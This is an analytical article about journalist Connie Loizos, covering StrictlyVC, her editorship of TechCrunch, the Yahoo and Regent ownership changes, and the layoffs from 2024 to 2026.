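The Athens event returned that spring as part of Panathēnea, a technology festival. Endeavor Greece, a group that supports entrepreneurs, organized it with TechCrunch and the National Bank of Greece, and gave an enthusiastic account of it in *A Room Full of Possibility* (2026). Loizos interviewed three investors. Iliana Magra of the newspaper Kathimerini then moderated a session on whether customers need a product badly enough to buy it, after which Loizos interviewed the founders of two companies that use AI to make films and other entertainment.

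One of the investors, Niko Bonatsos of Verdict Capital, was looking for the "Giannis Antetokounmpo of startups", a reference to the Greek basketball star. Another, Andreas Stavropoulos of Threshold Ventures, advised founders in small countries to plan for a global market from the first day. Endeavor Greece was convinced afterward that Greece would produce many more global companies. Loizos and Gove released the investors' panel as a podcast on June 2, with a title about SpaceX, AI valuations and "where to bet next".

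## TechCrunch and the sale of StrictlyVC, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 TechCrunch hired Loizos as its Silicon Valley editor, and she kept publishing StrictlyVC. TechCrunch was much larger than StrictlyVC but wrote about many of the same people. Michael Arrington, a blogger who later became a venture capitalist, founded it in 2005 to cover young internet companies and their investors. AOL bought it in 2010 for roughly $25 million, according to Axios. By the time Loizos took charge in 2023, it also covered subjects such as cryptocurrency and cybersecurity, and ran a large annual conference called Disrupt.

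### Two publications on one subject

Loizos's job was to lead coverage of the Bay Area technology scene, according to They Got Acquired, but she also kept reporting. The stories listed in gsmcompare's *Connie Loizos*, a copy of her TechCrunch author page, include one about Michael Moritz, a journalist turned investor, leaving the venture firm Sequoia Capital after 38 years.

For eight years, Loizos worked for TechCrunch while owning StrictlyVC, so she gained personally from anything that made the newsletter more popular. No public account of the arrangement explains how she chose where to publish a scoop, whether TechCrunch had any say over StrictlyVC's sponsors, or what she had to disclose. Norwest and Lightspeed supported StrictlyVC events in 2018, and a TechCrunch editor could expect to cover both firms. StrictlyVC's subscribers saw her thank them, but people who read only TechCrunch may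 not have known about the connection.

M.G. Siegler, a former TechCrunch writer who became a venture capitalist, recalls that AOL "quickly shot down" an earlier attempt to combine TechCrunch with investing through a fund called CrunchFund. A sponsored newsletter creates a milder conflict of interest. A journalist with a stake in a startup can make money if favorable coverage raises its value, whereas Loizos's sponsors were buying publicity, and she could look for another if one left.

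Matthew Panzarino, TechCrunch's longtime editor-in-chief, thought closeness to the industry was part of the job. In an interview excerpted in *TechCrunch's Panzarino on its role in tech news* (Roush, 2023), Nilay Patel of The Verge asked how TechCrunch could do independent journalism while being so enmeshed in the business it covered. Panzarino replied that it had to be close enough to the fire to "feel the heat" without being "hypnotized by the flames". He thought TechCrunch differed from a large newspaper's technology desk because it tried to get as near to new ideas as possible, and faster. His image describes the risk well, but it doesn't help an editor tell when a reporter has got too close.

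### The 2023 deal

Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of Yahoo, which had owned TechCrunch since 2021, proposed buying StrictlyVC. Loizos told Axios that she had not intended to sell, and that TechCrunch was "the only home I could see for it". This was probably true, because any other publisher would have acquired a newsletter whose author worked for a competitor.

Yahoo was then buying small companies to add to its larger businesses. A week earlier it had bought CommonStock, a social network for investors, to strengthen Yahoo Finance, and in April it had bought the gaming company Wagr for Yahoo Sports. StrictlyVC was to play a similar part at TechCrunch, as a sub-brand that kept its own name and daily newsletter. When Yahoo announced the deal, it did not disclose the price, and plans for how StrictlyVC and TechCrunch would work together were still under discussion.

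Yahoo announced at the same time that Loizos would succeed Panzarino, who stayed on as an adviser until the end of the year. She became general manager as well as editor-in-chief. The heads of Yahoo Mail, Yahoo Sports and Yahoo Finance were also general managers, so Yahoo evidently wanted her to run TechCrunch as a business as well as edit it.

The sale removed one conflict of interest, because Loizos no longer owned a publication that competed with her employer's, but her new title created another. She would be responsible for TechCrunch's income from conferences and advertising while supervising reporters who wrote about companies that might pay for either. She had also done both the reporting and the selling at StrictlyVC, but there the conflict put only her own newsletter at risk.

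Accounts differ on the date of the deal and the buyer. Yahoo announced the purchase and Loizos's appointment together on August 29, 2023, saying it "will acquire" StrictlyVC. Loizos dates the purchase to September on her StrictlyVC page. The copied author page at gsmcompare puts the purchase in August and the appointment in September. Most likely Yahoo agreed to the purchase in August and completed it in September, around the time Loizos started the job. Axios named TechCrunch, then part of Yahoo, as the buyer in its headline, but Yahoo named itself in its announcement. The difference mattered in 2025, when Yahoo sold TechCrunch and could in principle have kept StrictlyVC.

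### What Loizos said she would do

Loizos set out her plans in a post on the day of the announcement. Roush (2023), in *Loizos named editor in chief of TechCrunch*, quotes the main points on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. TechCrunch would focus more on startups and venture capital, do more original reporting, and spend much more of its time on "stories that no one else is telling you". It would also offer more newsletters, more video and "more intimate events".

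Much of this came from StrictlyVC. Ten years earlier, StrictlyVC had complained on its Mission page that technology sites repeated one another's small stories. Loizos now ran one of the largest of those sites. She promised only to spend less time on big news, not to ignore it. In Yahoo's announcement she said that readers "want to know why, not just what", and that TechCrunch would dig further into founders' stories. Explaining why a company succeeded or failed usually takes longer than reporting that it raised money, so it requires more reporters or fewer stories. Founders' stories also depend on the founders' cooperation, as her profile of Neil Patel had.

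She set no targets, so the plan is hard to judge by numbers. TechCrunch's decisions about its staff and products are a better guide.

### The cuts of January 2024

TechCrunch laid off about eight people in the last week of January 2024, five months after Loizos's appointment. Roush's *ME Burns among the TechCrunch layoffs* (2024) reported that one was Matt Burns, who had worked there since 2008 and been managing editor since 2017. He was also responsible for the editorial side of events such as Disrupt. Another managing editor, Darrell Etherington, also lost his job, according to Subscription Insider's *TechCrunch+ Subscription Membership Ending Amid Broader Industry Shifts*. CanIndia's *TechCrunch lays off several employees, including managing editors* reported that Catherine Shu, a writer at TechCrunch for 12 years, was also laid off and announced that she was looking for work in Taipei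 or remotely.

TechCrunch said that week it would also close TechCrunch+, its paid subscription service. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the changes would mean more original reporting and were "not about cost-cutting". An internal memo described a new focus on the investors, founders and startups of Silicon Valley.

The stated reasons closely match Loizos's plans, but the denial about costs is hard to accept in full, because dismissing eight people saves money even if TechCrunch had other motives. Some of those who left were editors, and a publication can cut editors and still publish more original work if it spends the savings on reporters. Shu's departure doesn't fit that explanation. January was also a bad month elsewhere in the news business, with the Los Angeles Times cutting at least 115 jobs.

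TechCrunch+ began in February 2019 as Extra Crunch and opened with a very long feature about Patreon, which helps writers and artists sell subscriptions. Danny Crichton, the founding editor of Extra Crunch, called the choice "an intentional irony" in Lux Capital's *TechCrunch+ Termination*. Siegler thought such a service was hard to staff because anyone who understands venture capital well enough to write analysis that investors will pay for can earn several times as much at a venture firm, and a reporter who knows cloud computing could triple their salary by moving to Amazon. Crichton himself had gone to work for a venture firm.

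Closing the service made TechCrunch's business more like StrictlyVC's, which Loizos knew how to run. It also ended income from readers, who pay for coverage they trust, and made TechCrunch rely more on companies that want readers' attention. Time and Quartz had also ended their digital subscriptions, and Business Insider had loosened its paywall.

Loizos also replaced the website. The old design dated from 2018, when TechCrunch lacked the money and staff for much beyond getting stories out, and she called the result "almost brutally utilitarian". By the year before the relaunch, the software behind it was "crumbling pretty dramatically", she wrote in a post that Roush quotes in *TechCrunch unveils new website*. The new site was faster and easier to navigate, and Loizos said she was "ecstatic" about its tools for following a big story as it happened. These tools are useful mainly for news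 that everyone covers. Loizos had promised more of a different kind of news, but she had also said that TechCrunch would keep readers up to date on the biggest stories.

### The sale to Regent

On March 21, 2025, less than 19 months after buying StrictlyVC, Yahoo announced that it was selling TechCrunch to Regent, an investment firm. Regent had bought Foundry, the publisher of PCWorld, Macworld and CIO, earlier that week and wanted to build a group of technology publications. The companies did not disclose the price. Axios' *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* reported that the deal needed no regulatory review, which US authorities normally require above roughly $100 million, so the price was presumably below that. Yahoo kept a small stake of undisclosed size, according to AIN, and also kept Engadget, its other technology news site.

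StrictlyVC evidently went to Regent as part of TechCrunch, since StrictlyVC and TechCrunch were still running events together in 2026. Loizos had therefore sold her newsletter to one company and within two years was producing it for another. This is a normal risk of selling a business and staying to run it, but a larger one when the buyer is a conglomerate with many properties to rearrange.

Loizos explained the sale to readers in a post quoted in *Why Yahoo decided to sell TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025). She wrote that TechCrunch's "DNA is simply different" from that of Yahoo's other properties. Yahoo Sports, Yahoo News and Yahoo Finance were good at collecting and distributing material produced by others, while TechCrunch did original reporting and analysis. She added that the team would have the freedom and support it needed under Regent.

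This explanation has some merit, and Axios also thought that journalism was not Yahoo's main business. But that was just as plain in 2023, when Lanzone told Axios that Yahoo would keep investing in its technology sites. The explanation also doesn't account for Yahoo's decision to keep Engadget. Loizos was announcing the sale for a business she managed, to readers and staff who would be worried, so she was unlikely to dwell on why Yahoo had changed its mind.

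She said the timing made sense because TechCrunch was "steadily regrowing its readership" while much of the news industry suffered from AI-generated summaries and the changes at Twitter. She credited the growth to putting readers first, reporting important news without bias, and showing the "wild, often ridiculous, human side of the tech world". "Regrowing" implies an earlier decline, and she gave no figures in the passage. AIN cites an estimate of 12.6 million visits in February 2025 from SimilarWeb, which measures web traffic, but one month's figure can't confirm a trend. Her claim is plausible even after the layoffs, since a site that works properly may gain readers with a smaller staff. Growth in readership would not show that the journalism had improved, because repeating popular stories can also attract readers.

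In the same post, Loizos, by then general manager of TechCrunch, called it "the most influential voice chronicling innovation in Silicon Valley and beyond," according to *TechCrunch's New Owner* (2025), by the public relations firm Bospar. She had once warned peHUB's readers that a similar boast by Brightroll might be hyperbole.

### The end of the European staff

Loizos had written in a post that the deal would ensure "minimal disruption" to TechCrunch's operations. According to Carmona's (2025) summary of the post in *TechCrunch acquired by Regent, ending Yahoo ownership*, the journalists would stay in place apart from a change of office. Ingrid Lunden, a London-based news editor who had been at TechCrunch for more than 13 years, left at the end of April. Waugh (2025) reported in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage* that around ten people had lost their jobs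 by June as TechCrunch withdrew from Britain and the rest of Europe. They included Mike Butcher, the editor-at-large, who had spent 18 years with the site.

The people who left described the decision differently. In a statement reproduced in Silicon Canals' *Adieu TechCrunch Europe*, Butcher wrote that Regent had acquired TechCrunch "and its staff in the US", which suggests that the Europeans were never part of the purchase. Romain Dillet, another journalist, wrote that Regent had bought TechCrunch and then "laid off most of the international team", according to BusinessCloud. If Butcher was right, Loizos's assurance about the journalists was wrong when she gave it, at least for Europe, although she may not have known what would happen to them. Dillet's account implies instead that the new owner broke the assurance within three months.

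Regent's chairman, Michael Reinstein, denied that TechCrunch was retreating from Europe. In a statement, he called the changes "realignment and reinforcement" and pointed to Foundry's journalists around the world (Roush, 2025, *TechCrunch says it's not backing out of Europe*). Dan Taylor, a former managing editor of the European site Tech.eu, replied that Reinstein had turned "a business decision into a reputation disaster" and ignored the harm to staff (Press Gazette, *Techcrunch owner says he is doubling down on Europe after staff axed*).

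Reinstein's argument is weak. Foundry's best-known titles cover computers and corporate technology, so their writers are not an obvious replacement for people who had spent more than a decade meeting European founders. Dillet thought the owners had decided that startup coverage outside the United States "wasn't essential", which would be consistent with the 2024 memo's emphasis on Silicon Valley. But the change meant less original reporting on startups, although Loizos had promised more, and it left TechCrunch holding StrictlyVC evenings in Athens with no editorial staff in Europe.

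### Loizos's position in December 2026

TechCrunch made further cuts in the week of November 30, 2026, laying off at least two reporters who covered the subject Loizos had put first in 2023. One was Dominic-Madori Davis, a senior reporter who had covered startups and venture capital since 2022, as Roush reported in *Davis among the TechCrunch layoffs* (2026). The other was Marina Temkin, who had interviewed Lior Susan at StrictlyVC's San Francisco event in 2026 and had once written for Venture Capital Journal. In *Reporter Temkin among the TechCrunch layoffs* (Roush, 2026), she describes some of her best work as breaking news of deals and "explaining where the money is flowing", which is close to what StrictlyVC was for.

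An editor and Theresa Loconsolo, the senior producer of TechCrunch's main podcast, *Equity*, also lost their jobs. Loconsolo had produced more than 400 episodes and managed the show's move to video, according to Roush (2026), in *Producer Loconsolo among TechCrunch layoffs*. Loizos had also promised more video. Business Insider was also laying off journalists that week. TechCrunch may yet hire replacements, but for now it has fewer people to do the reporting that Loizos said would set it apart.

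Roush's reports on the layoffs mention no change in Loizos's job. In September 2026, her StrictlyVC page still listed her as general manager and editor-in-chief, but it also named Yahoo as TechCrunch's parent company, 18 months after the sale, so she had probably not updated it. The June 2026 description of *StrictlyVC Download* is better evidence that she was still editor-in-chief under Regent, though it doesn't mention the general manager role.
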